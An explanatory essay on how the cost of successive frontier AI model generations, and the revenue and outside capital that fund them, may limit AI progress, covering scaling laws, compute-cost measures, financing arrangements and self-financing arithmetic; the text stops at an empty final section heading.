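# Capital and revenue as limits on successive generations of frontier AI models

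## What a generation of frontier models costs and who pays

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. To build one, a developer runs tens of thousands of specialized chips for months, first on experiments and then on the final training run, which produces the model it releases. The industry calls the calculation these chips perform "compute" and measures it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model generation is a developer's new top model together with the research, experiments and hardware needed to produce it. Each generation has cost several times more than the one before, and someone has to pay for it before the new model earns any revenue.

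That need for money in advance bears on the much-debated forecast of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the next round of research, so that progress speeds up sharply. In the software-driven version, AI systems improve the algorithms for training and running models while the stock of chips stays about the same. Developers pursue the loop openly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan that Anthropic has presented to investors. If every turn of the loop needs a generation of models several times more expensive than the last, investors and customers can stop it by declining to pay. If AI systems can find enough improvements using chips already installed, money matters mostly beforehand, for building the chips and models that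 start the process.

### Why equal gains need multiplied spending

Developers spend more each time because performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. The classic measurement dates from 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of very different sizes and recorded their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With model size and data chosen well, loss fell as a small power of compute:

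L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Another 11% cut takes another factor of ten, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute under this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version with a floor below which the loss cannot fall, however much compute is used. In that version too, an exponent this small means that large increases in compute bring only modest reductions in loss.

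Customers pay for what a model can do, so scores on tests of ability matter more than loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Holding the developer and release period constant, they found that ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds). A model that answers half the questions correctly would rise to 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also fits the best attainable scores with an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top.

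Algorithms also improved over the same period. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared across the field between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But the compute used for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Below the frontier, the compute major developers needed to reach one fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50, so old capabilities become cheaper even as new ones become more expensive. Their data end in March 2025.

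In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since late 2024. Training compute for frontier language models has multiplied by about five every year since 2020. These trends are consistent with a logarithmic relationship, in which multiplying inputs produces steady gains. Yet the comparable pace was only 6 points a year for models without "reasoning", the training that gets a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The new method more than doubled the gain from the same sort of effort, so the logarithm describes progress within a method better than progress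 across methods.

### Four costs that often go by one name

Accurate figures for what a model cost can differ by a factor of twenty or more because they refer to different things.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chip time for one run, at rental prices or as a share of the hardware's lifetime cost | Experiments, failed runs, staff |
| R&D compute | All compute for developing models over a period, including final runs | Serving customers, staff |
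| Purchase price of the cluster | Chips, servers, networking and sometimes the building, bought outright | Electricity and upkeep; the value left in the hardware after the run |
| Whole compute bill | R&D compute plus inference, the running of finished models | Staff and other expenses |

Headlines most often quote the cost of the final training run, and the strikingly low figure that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its V3 model covered only that run. The standard historical study is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They estimated the cost of the chips, servers and network used to train 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They assumed that hardware loses a little over a quarter of its value each year, assigned each run a share of the cost based on how long it used the hardware, and added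 electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Any single estimate for a model trained on ordinary AI chips could be off by a factor of three or four, but the trend is more certain. Costs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6 times a year. Growth has since accelerated to 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026.

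Before a model's final training run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to this earlier work, using press reports of the company's finances. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted the full $2 billion in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year. The largest, GPT-4.5, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all the final runs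 together was around $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending.

The OpenAI figures are thin evidence because they cover one company in one year and come from documents it showed investors before the year was over. The Hong Kong stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, then allowed a check. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the R&D compute spending the two companies disclosed, $141 million and $216 million respectively over about a year, with the estimated cost of the models each released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% if that model's family is left out. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured dollars. Experiments leave chips idle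 more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

Even with that allowance, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was about ten times its final-run spending. Cottier and colleagues had assumed in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI's covers everything it researched that year. But a company at the frontier cannot produce the final run without the research that shaped it, so R&D compute is the better guide to what investors must fund. Looking only at final runs can also make frontier development seem to be getting cheaper when R&D compute spending is rising. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9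 billion.

Buying the hardware costs much more than the amortized cost of a training run, because the buyer pays up front for the cluster's whole useful life. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million, twenty times the amortized cost of the run. The relevant unit today is a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a million US homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. That is broadly consistent with the site of about 1.1 gigawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which cost roughly $35 billion according to Epoch AI.

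The site costs about $8.5 billion a year, which includes the $38 billion spread over the equipment's life, a return for investors and operating costs. This depends on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI calculates that the annual cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. A developer that rents pays roughly the annual cost, while the owner of the building has to raise the $38 billion.

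The fourth measure also includes inference, on which OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024, bringing its compute bill for that year to nearly $7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Spending on inference for customers grows with sales and brings in revenue right away, whereas companies spend on R&D compute before the resulting model exists and may not earn the money back. At Z.ai in the first half of 2025, R&D compute made up 59% of all expenses and inference 3%.

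Total compute spending has since exceeded all the earlier measures. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

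### How spending turns into compute

A simple identity connects these sums to the progress they pay for:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Price-performance, the compute that a dollar of hardware provides after inflation, has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If a developer spends $100 million on a final training run this year and wants five times the compute next year, in line with the trend, better chips provide a factor of 1.49. Spending has to rise by the remaining factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, to $336 million. After three years of this growth, the run uses 125 times the original compute and costs $3.8 billion. With a constant budget of $100 million, the developer would have 3.3 times the original compute after three years.

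When compute grows fivefold a year, a developer gets a tenfold increase, and the gain in ability that comes with it, about every 17 months. If compute grew only through better chips, the same increase would take nearly six years.

The observed 3.5-fold growth in cost and 1.49-fold growth in price-performance multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. Some of that agreement is luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. Chips also improve in jumps. Price-performance hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Developers that rent chips pay the market price, which can rise. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by around 30% that year because supply was tight.

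The identity applies best to the total compute that a company or the industry buys in a year. The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than spending for a while if the developer trains for longer or takes chips from other work. The stock of chips can also grow while spending stays flat, because each year's purchases add to machines that still work. The identity does not cover algorithms, which change how much a given amount of compute achieves.

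### Who pays whom

Customers and shareholders provide the money. Customers buy subscriptions, or pay by the amount of text processed when they build a model into their own software. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Shareholders cover the costs that revenue does not. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it.

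AI developers spend most of their money on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent it from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Anthropic has also agreed to pay a rival, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent one of its data centres and part of another. Google and Meta mostly own the chips their AI laboratories use, so their established businesses can cover the cost.

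The companies that rent out AI compute are mainly the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Together they held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They pay builders and power suppliers, and they buy chips from Nvidia or have their own designs made, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Until recently, cash from their businesses covered this spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets, would exceed that cash in the third quarter of the year. They have to fund any excess from savings, by borrowing or by selling new shares.

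Lenders have also begun to pay for chips and buildings directly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of such debt for a single Anthropic project. For the chips, investors led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company created to buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

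The data centres are financed in the same way, but through different companies. Five sets of project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that they will rent to Fluidstack, an operator that supplies Anthropic. Google bears part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. Broadcom and Google take on these risks because they profit when more TPUs go into use. This arrangement is usually called vendor-supported financing.

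Builders and chip makers are therefore paid first, by lenders and hyperscalers. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The model developer starts paying rent once the machines arrive, and customers pay last, for models trained on them. Until then, the financing depends on the developer's purchase commitment, a contract to pay for future compute whether or not the developer earns the expected revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

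## The case that funding will slow later generations

Whoever pays for a generation of models in advance is betting on revenue from a product that does not exist yet. The argument that funding will slow AI progress starts from that bet. At its strongest it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress at today's pace requires several times more spending on each generation. People who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion deny this. They think AI systems will find better algorithms fast enough to make up for missing hardware.
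2. Within a few generations, the cost exceeds what any company can pay from its own cash. People who expect revenue to pay for the growth deny this, because they expect the cash to grow as fast as the cost.
3. Outside funders pay for one generation, wait for its returns and then decide about the next. This is false if capital markets or governments would pay far ahead of revenue.
4. The returns may come too late, or be too small, to justify the next generation. The revenue view denies this as well.
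5. Therefore spending stops multiplying, compute grows little faster than chips get cheaper, and frontier progress slows.

The argument depends heavily on the "may" in the fourth premise. Even if the earlier premises are true, spending can keep multiplying as long as AI earns enough in time. The conclusion is that progress will slow, not stop.

### How large the slowdown would be

In the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimated how far compute growth would fall. He tracks training systems, meaning all the chips, networking and buildings that a developer assembles for the largest training run of the day, valued at their purchase price. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The systems behind GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 in 2024 had about 100,000 of the faster H100 chips and cost $4–5 billion. His example for 2026 is the site in Abilene, Texas, that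 Oracle runs for OpenAI, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at a cost of $22–28 billion.

Computing speed rose about 160-fold in the four years from the first system to the last, or 3.55-fold a year. Between 2024 and 2026, cost rose 2.35-fold a year and computing speed per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year. Together these imply that speed rose 3.3-fold a year, a little below 3.55 because they cover only the later two years. If cost keeps rising 2.35-fold a year, a system will cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov calls the 2028 price "borderline plausible". He thinks a system at the 2030 price probably cannot be built unless AI has become much more capable by then.

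Suppose spending on the largest system then stays at $140 billion. Compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, and the arithmetic is short:

3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000

1.4²²·⁶ ≈ 2,000

The 2,000-fold increase that took six years, from 2022 to 2028, would take more than 22 years to repeat, until about 2050. This estimate depends on how fast hardware improves, and falls to 19 years if price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, Epoch AI's newer figure.

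A reader who replied to the post counted chips instead of dollars. In the reader's model, compute for a training run grows with the number of chips that factories produce, the efficiency of each chip and the share of all chips that the run uses. The share stops growing when investment does. The reader guessed that production would still grow 1.3 times a year and efficiency 1.2 times, so compute would grow about 1.55 times a year. The reader suggested that chip makers' profit explained part of the difference from Nesov's figure of 1.4. Nvidia earns very large margins on its chips, and if demand stalled, prices would fall and the same money would buy more chips.

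Nesov answered that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost. Removing them would multiply compute per dollar by 2.5, but only once, and would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. If prices fell before 2029, the extra compute would arrive during the years of fast growth and make the later slowdown look sharper.

He conceded more on the assumption that spending stays flat for two decades. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money. Twenty-five years later, a single hyperscaler could spend about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI follows the same course, spending grows by an average of about 1.1 times a year. Compute grows by 1.4 times that, which again gives about 1.55 times a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years and end around 2045. The two agreed that this was roughly plausible. On that estimate, compute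 would grow about three times slower than it does today, instead of nearly four times slower.

Their agreement rests on guesses about the 2030s and 2040s, and one worry in the same discussion is that the slowdown could be deeper. Growing chip sales fund the research that improves chips, so if sales stop growing, price-performance might improve much more slowly than 1.4 times a year. Nesov replied that chip advances take many years to arrive, so the 2030s may still benefit from the research of the 2020s. He also doubts that spending would follow a smooth curve, and expects a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base. He is describing a world in which AI never has its commercial breakthrough, which he does not particularly expect but cannot confidently rule out.

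### The projected path against what companies have built

The path to 2028 can be checked against Epoch AI's data on the largest AI data centres. Epoch measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined speed. The record for a single site has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024. This rate is based on only ten records, each an uncertain estimate, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1.

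| Year | Nesov's largest training system (H100-equivalents) | His cost | Largest single site, built or planned (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | $4–5 billion | 100,000 (xAI's Colossus 1, September) |
| 2026 | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion | 1.1 million (xAI's Colossus 2, July) |
| 2028 | 15 million | $140 billion | 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion, planned for January) |

Compute in 2026 closely matched the projection. The July figure for Colossus 2 is a forecast that Epoch AI made in June, but in November Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed the site as the world's largest. Abilene was then running at about 824 megawatts, third by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Costs were higher than Nesov assumed, with Epoch AI's typical figure for a gigawatt site, $38 billion, about 50% more than his figure for Abilene.

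The plans fall behind Nesov's trend in 2028. The record would grow about 2.2 times a year between July 2026 and January 2028, then have to quadruple within months to reach 15 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater site at about 5 million each even when complete. Nesov had noticed the lack of announcements himself. In the comments, he judged a two-gigawatt site more likely for 2028 than the five gigawatts his trend required, and moved the larger sites to 2029–2031.

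A lack of money probably doesn't explain the gap. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows combined spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, enough for five of the $140 billion systems. Developers also spread their compute over many sites. OpenAI internally forecasts a total in the "low double-digit" gigawatts at the end of 2027, several times what any single campus will have. A training run can in principle span several campuses, although Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this at the frontier.

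The same Vanguard chart contains better support for the funding argument. After 2027, analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Nesov's calculation assumes the same plateau, and his $770 billion system would take almost two-thirds of that expenditure in 2030. But analysts' forecasts have recently been unreliable even for the current year. Their consensus for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The flat forecast for 2030 may show only that few analysts are willing to publish a higher one.

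### How soon the sums outgrow the funders

The hyperscalers are the richest companies that pay for AI from their own business, and their spending is already growing faster than the cash that business generates. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites Epoch AI data in which their capital expenditure grows about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. The effect is clearest at Amazon, where operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026. Its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

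AI developers without a rich parent company reached that point long ago. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, added up the capital that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had received since their founding. OpenAI had received about $62 billion, and the total was growing 2.2 times a year. Anthropic had received $30 billion, growing 3.5 times a year, and xAI $22 billion, growing 3.3 times. He then extended the three trends, "recklessly" in his own word, and compared them with pools of money that exist today:

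| Date | The three companies' combined capital on trend | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | $780 billion | All US venture capital under management: $1.2 trillion |
| July 2030 | $23 trillion | All sovereign wealth funds: $14.3 trillion; the US stock market: $62 trillion |
| July 2033 | over $860 trillion | All the world's wealth: about $500 trillion |

Long before 2033, then, either the growth slows or AI itself creates most of the wealth that pays for it. The table is weaker evidence of when this will happen. Venture capital is a poor measure of the money available in 2027, since the companies were already turning to debt and sovereign funds when Heninger wrote. He also leaves open how much of the stock and bond markets could go to AI.

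His method also assumes that the companies spend what they raise, which has since proved false for Anthropic. The trend implied that it would have raised roughly $120 billion in total by late October 2026. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of that, because its customers had been paying for much of its growth. But its spending on compute was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending keeps quadrupling every year, compute alone would use up the $131 billion in about fifteen months if revenue covered none of it.

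Heninger's second reason for doubt was the companies' own revenue forecasts. In 2025 OpenAI projected revenue of $100–125 billion for 2029, which implied growth of about 1.5 times a year. At its past growth rate of 3.2 times a year, revenue would have reached $1.4 trillion. He concluded that either revenue would exceed the companies' projections or capital could not keep growing at its current rate for much longer. The projections now look too low, at least at Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was half of the $34.5 billion it had projected for all of 2027 in its optimistic case.

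The fourth premise therefore depends less on past forecasts than on how large the market can become. A reply to Heninger's study estimated that, without much better models, one company could earn about $100 billion a year. Five million well-paid professionals each paying $20,000 a year for an assistant would bring in that much, and advertising to OpenAI's free users might too. The reply predicted that such markets would visibly start to fill up between 2026 and 2028. If AI systems could do whole jobs without supervision, the market would be wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. The size of the market therefore depends on whether the next models can do those jobs, and investors have to pay for the models before they can find out.

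### Why funders pay in steps

Under that kind of uncertainty, investing in stages costs less on average than committing all the money at the outset. Suppose that scaling up takes three stages costing $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, and that the first two each have an even chance of showing that the next is not worth building. An investor who commits to all three at the outset spends $1.11 trillion whatever happens. One who waits for results spends $10 billion for certain, $100 billion with a probability of one half and $1 trillion with a probability of one quarter, which averages $310 billion. Waiting delays the later stages by an amount that depends on how long each stage takes to show a result.

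Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argue that this time is growing. By lead time they mean the interval between planning a project and deploying the model it produces. A larger developer has to build things that take longer:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
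| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by about a year. The investor in the example would wait longer at every stage, and compute would grow more slowly even if every result were good. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which Epoch AI cites as a sign that funders resist skipping stages.

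The rate of one year per tenfold increase depends heavily on the last row, the new chip factory. A straight line through the midpoints of all six rows rises by about a year for each factor of ten, but by only eight or nine months without that row. In its closing caveat, Epoch AI also uses eight months as its main estimate and calls four months plausible.

The date for a trillion-dollar cluster is more uncertain. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2 times a year, and at that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. But growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases. If developers planned later stages while building earlier ones, an extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years. A five-year delay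 requires the waits to add up, with each stage starting only after the previous one has shown results. The 2035 date therefore assumes that investors apply the third premise strictly.

Developments since September 2025 have mostly gone against the forecast. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, not 2.2-fold. At that rate, the same extrapolation reaches a trillion dollars in 2029, before any delay. Data centres have also been built faster than the table suggests. By November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) had found that gigawatt sites can take two years or less to build. The lead-time analysis had Hyperion ready in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to set the record for computing capacity in January 2028, though not yet at full size. Developers have also committed to new sites before seeing results from the previous one, as Anthropic's roughly $800 billion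 of commitments shows.

Chip factories remain the strongest part of the case. A new factory still takes years to build, and no developer has yet needed $300 billion worth of chips for itself. Epoch AI also named ways its argument could fail, though it expected none of them to prevent a slowdown. Investors might learn to predict a model's commercial value from its test scores instead of waiting for sales. A government might pay for speed, or automation might shorten construction.

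### When developers run out of other people's compute

Developers have so far grown faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, its compute grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so OpenAI grew faster by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year. The rest went to other developers and to uses such as choosing the posts and advertisements people see on social media.

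Frontier developers cannot increase their compute faster than the world's total forever, because their share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If more developers compete for the same chips, they reach the limit sooner.

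The newer figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* imply an even shorter time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock comes to grow at that rate and the two companies keep quadrupling theirs each year, their share goes from 20% to 80% in about three years. Much of the remaining compute is also under long contracts to other customers, and developers would have to pay a lot for it.

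Once a developer can no longer increase its share of the world's compute, its compute can quadruple each year only if the world's does. Chips improve by 1.49 times a year, so total spending has to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7 times. Epoch AI says more cautiously that capital expenditure would have to more than double every year. From a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, doubling brings annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, while growth of 2.7 times brings it to $19 trillion, or 17% of today's world output of $111 trillion. Epoch AI thinks spending on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the growth of the whole economy. This is a harder limit than any particular lender's reluctance, because the industry as a whole cannot outbid rivals for money and chips as a single company can.

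Two other sources of growth in training compute are running out. Developers can devote more of their compute to final training runs, which Epoch AI thought in 2025 could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in total compute slowed. They can also train for longer. The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, though it could happen anytime from 2025 to 2029.

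None of these limits stops growth suddenly, because flat spending still adds chips. If sales had been growing 2.5 times a year before spending levelled off, the world's compute would, ignoring retired chips, grow about 1.9 times in the first year, 1.7 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third. Growth would slowly approach the 1.49 times a year that better chips provide on their own.

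## The case that each generation earns the money for the next

The companies that build frontier models reject the idea that returns may come too late or be too small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that returns were already good but did not show in company accounts. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. That year it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on a third.

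| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, although both models on sale have earned twice what they cost. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company. On this view, the losses come from investing in a much larger model every year, before the previous one has finished earning its return. He compared the business to a drug maker that develops one drug, then ten if the first works, then a hundred.

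He sees two ways this could end. Models may reach a size beyond which they cannot grow, so that spending levels off. If the third model earned $20 billion and its successor also cost $10 billion, the company would make $10 billion in one year, more than the $8.9 billion it had lost up to then. Or models may stop getting better, in which case the company would have spent $10 billion on a third model that customers value no more than the second. The first two models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion, which would cover 11% of that cost. When costs grow tenfold with each model, the newest accounts for about 90% of all the money spent on training.

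### The self-financing condition

Suppose a generation costs C to develop and earns a gross profit of mC over its lifetime. Gross profit here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers, which is mostly inference. If the next generation costs gC, the company can pay for it from its own earnings only if

m ≥ g

This is the self-financing condition. When m is smaller than g, outsiders have to supply the difference:

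(g − m) × C

A model is profitable if m is greater than 1, but the company still needs outside money for each successor if m is less than g. In Amodei's example, m is 2 and g is 10, so outside investors must supply $800 million for the second model, $8 billion for the third and $80 billion for the fourth. That is 80% of the cost each time, but the amount grows tenfold with each model, which is faster than investors' wealth grows.

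The example overstates the company's profit because it counts all revenue as gross profit. Amodei mentioned the cost of inference but left it out of his figures. If inference cost half the revenue, m would be 1 and each model would only break even.

He restated the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, this time including inference. In this version, a model that cost $1 billion to develop brought in $4 billion and cost $1 billion to run. Its gross profit was $3 billion, or $2 billion after development costs. The successor again cost $10 billion, which was $7 billion more than the first model's gross profit.

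If costs grew more slowly, the same model could pay for its successor. Amodei said in that interview that the compute the industry builds each year, measured in gigawatts, was growing about threefold annually. With one generation a year, each costing three times the last, an m of 3 is exactly enough. But it leaves no room for a higher serving cost. If inference took half the revenue instead of a quarter, m would fall to 2:

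| Cost of the generation | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Profit after development | Cost of the next generation | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| $3 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| $9 billion | $36 billion | $18 billion | $9 billion | $27 billion | $9 billion |
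| $27 billion | $108 billion | $54 billion | $27 billion | $81 billion | $27 billion |

All four models make money, but investors still have to put in $40 billion, two-thirds of it for the last step. The company could avoid this by spending less. With an m of 2, it can double its spending every year without outside funding. Revenue would then limit its growth, but because chips improve, its compute would still grow about threefold a year instead of the usual fivefold.

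### A forecast hidden in the accounts

Amodei gave a second example in the February interview, which he said described the industry in a year or two. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to develop models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If its spending has been tripling each year, the current model cost about $17 billion to develop the year before and now earns a gross profit of $100 billion. That makes m about 6, twice what the self-financing condition requires.

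This result depends on customers buying everything the company has prepared to sell. Suppose it triples its compute spending to $300 billion for the following year. If revenue also triples, it makes a $150 billion profit. If revenue doubles, it breaks even, and if revenue stays the same, it loses $150 billion. Companies have to order compute long before they know what revenue will be, which Amodei called a "hellish demand prediction problem". He said a company that expected the boom in mid-2027 but got it in mid-2028 could go bankrupt, which is why Anthropic does not order more.

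If a company instead orders too little compute, it makes a profit because paying customers use chips it had meant for research, but it develops less. Good financial results are therefore hard to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Perhaps m had caught up with g, or perhaps Anthropic would have spent the money on research if it could have gotten the chips.

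### What GPT-5 earned

The most careful outside test of the claim is *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which estimates the revenue and costs of everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Gross profit was therefore about 0.4 times that spending (m ≈ 0.4), which was not enough to cover GPT-5's own development, let alone a successor's.

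GPT-5 earned a gross profit of roughly $500 million a month and would have needed ten months to recover $5 billion, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Collison had suggested to Amodei that models pay back in nine to twelve months. Amodei would not confirm a figure, though he said the business looked "very viable" when each model was considered separately. Nine months would be an excellent payback period if a model sold for years.

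Assigning research to one generation is partly arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the $5 billion paid for work that later models will use, and GPT-5 drew on research from before April. Whole-year figures avoid this problem but are no more favorable. OpenAI's gross profit for 2025 was about $4.3 billion, and it spent about $15 billion on research and development, so gross profit from its existing products covered less than a third of the cost of developing their successors.

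Free users make a bigger difference to the estimate. They accounted for 40–50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, and a company could reasonably call that marketing. Leaving out this spending raises GPT-5's gross profit to around $4 billion, still short of $5 billion. Sevilla and colleagues nevertheless think GPT-5 may have been a good investment, because a better model attracts customers and helps a company raise money for the next one.

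### What has changed since

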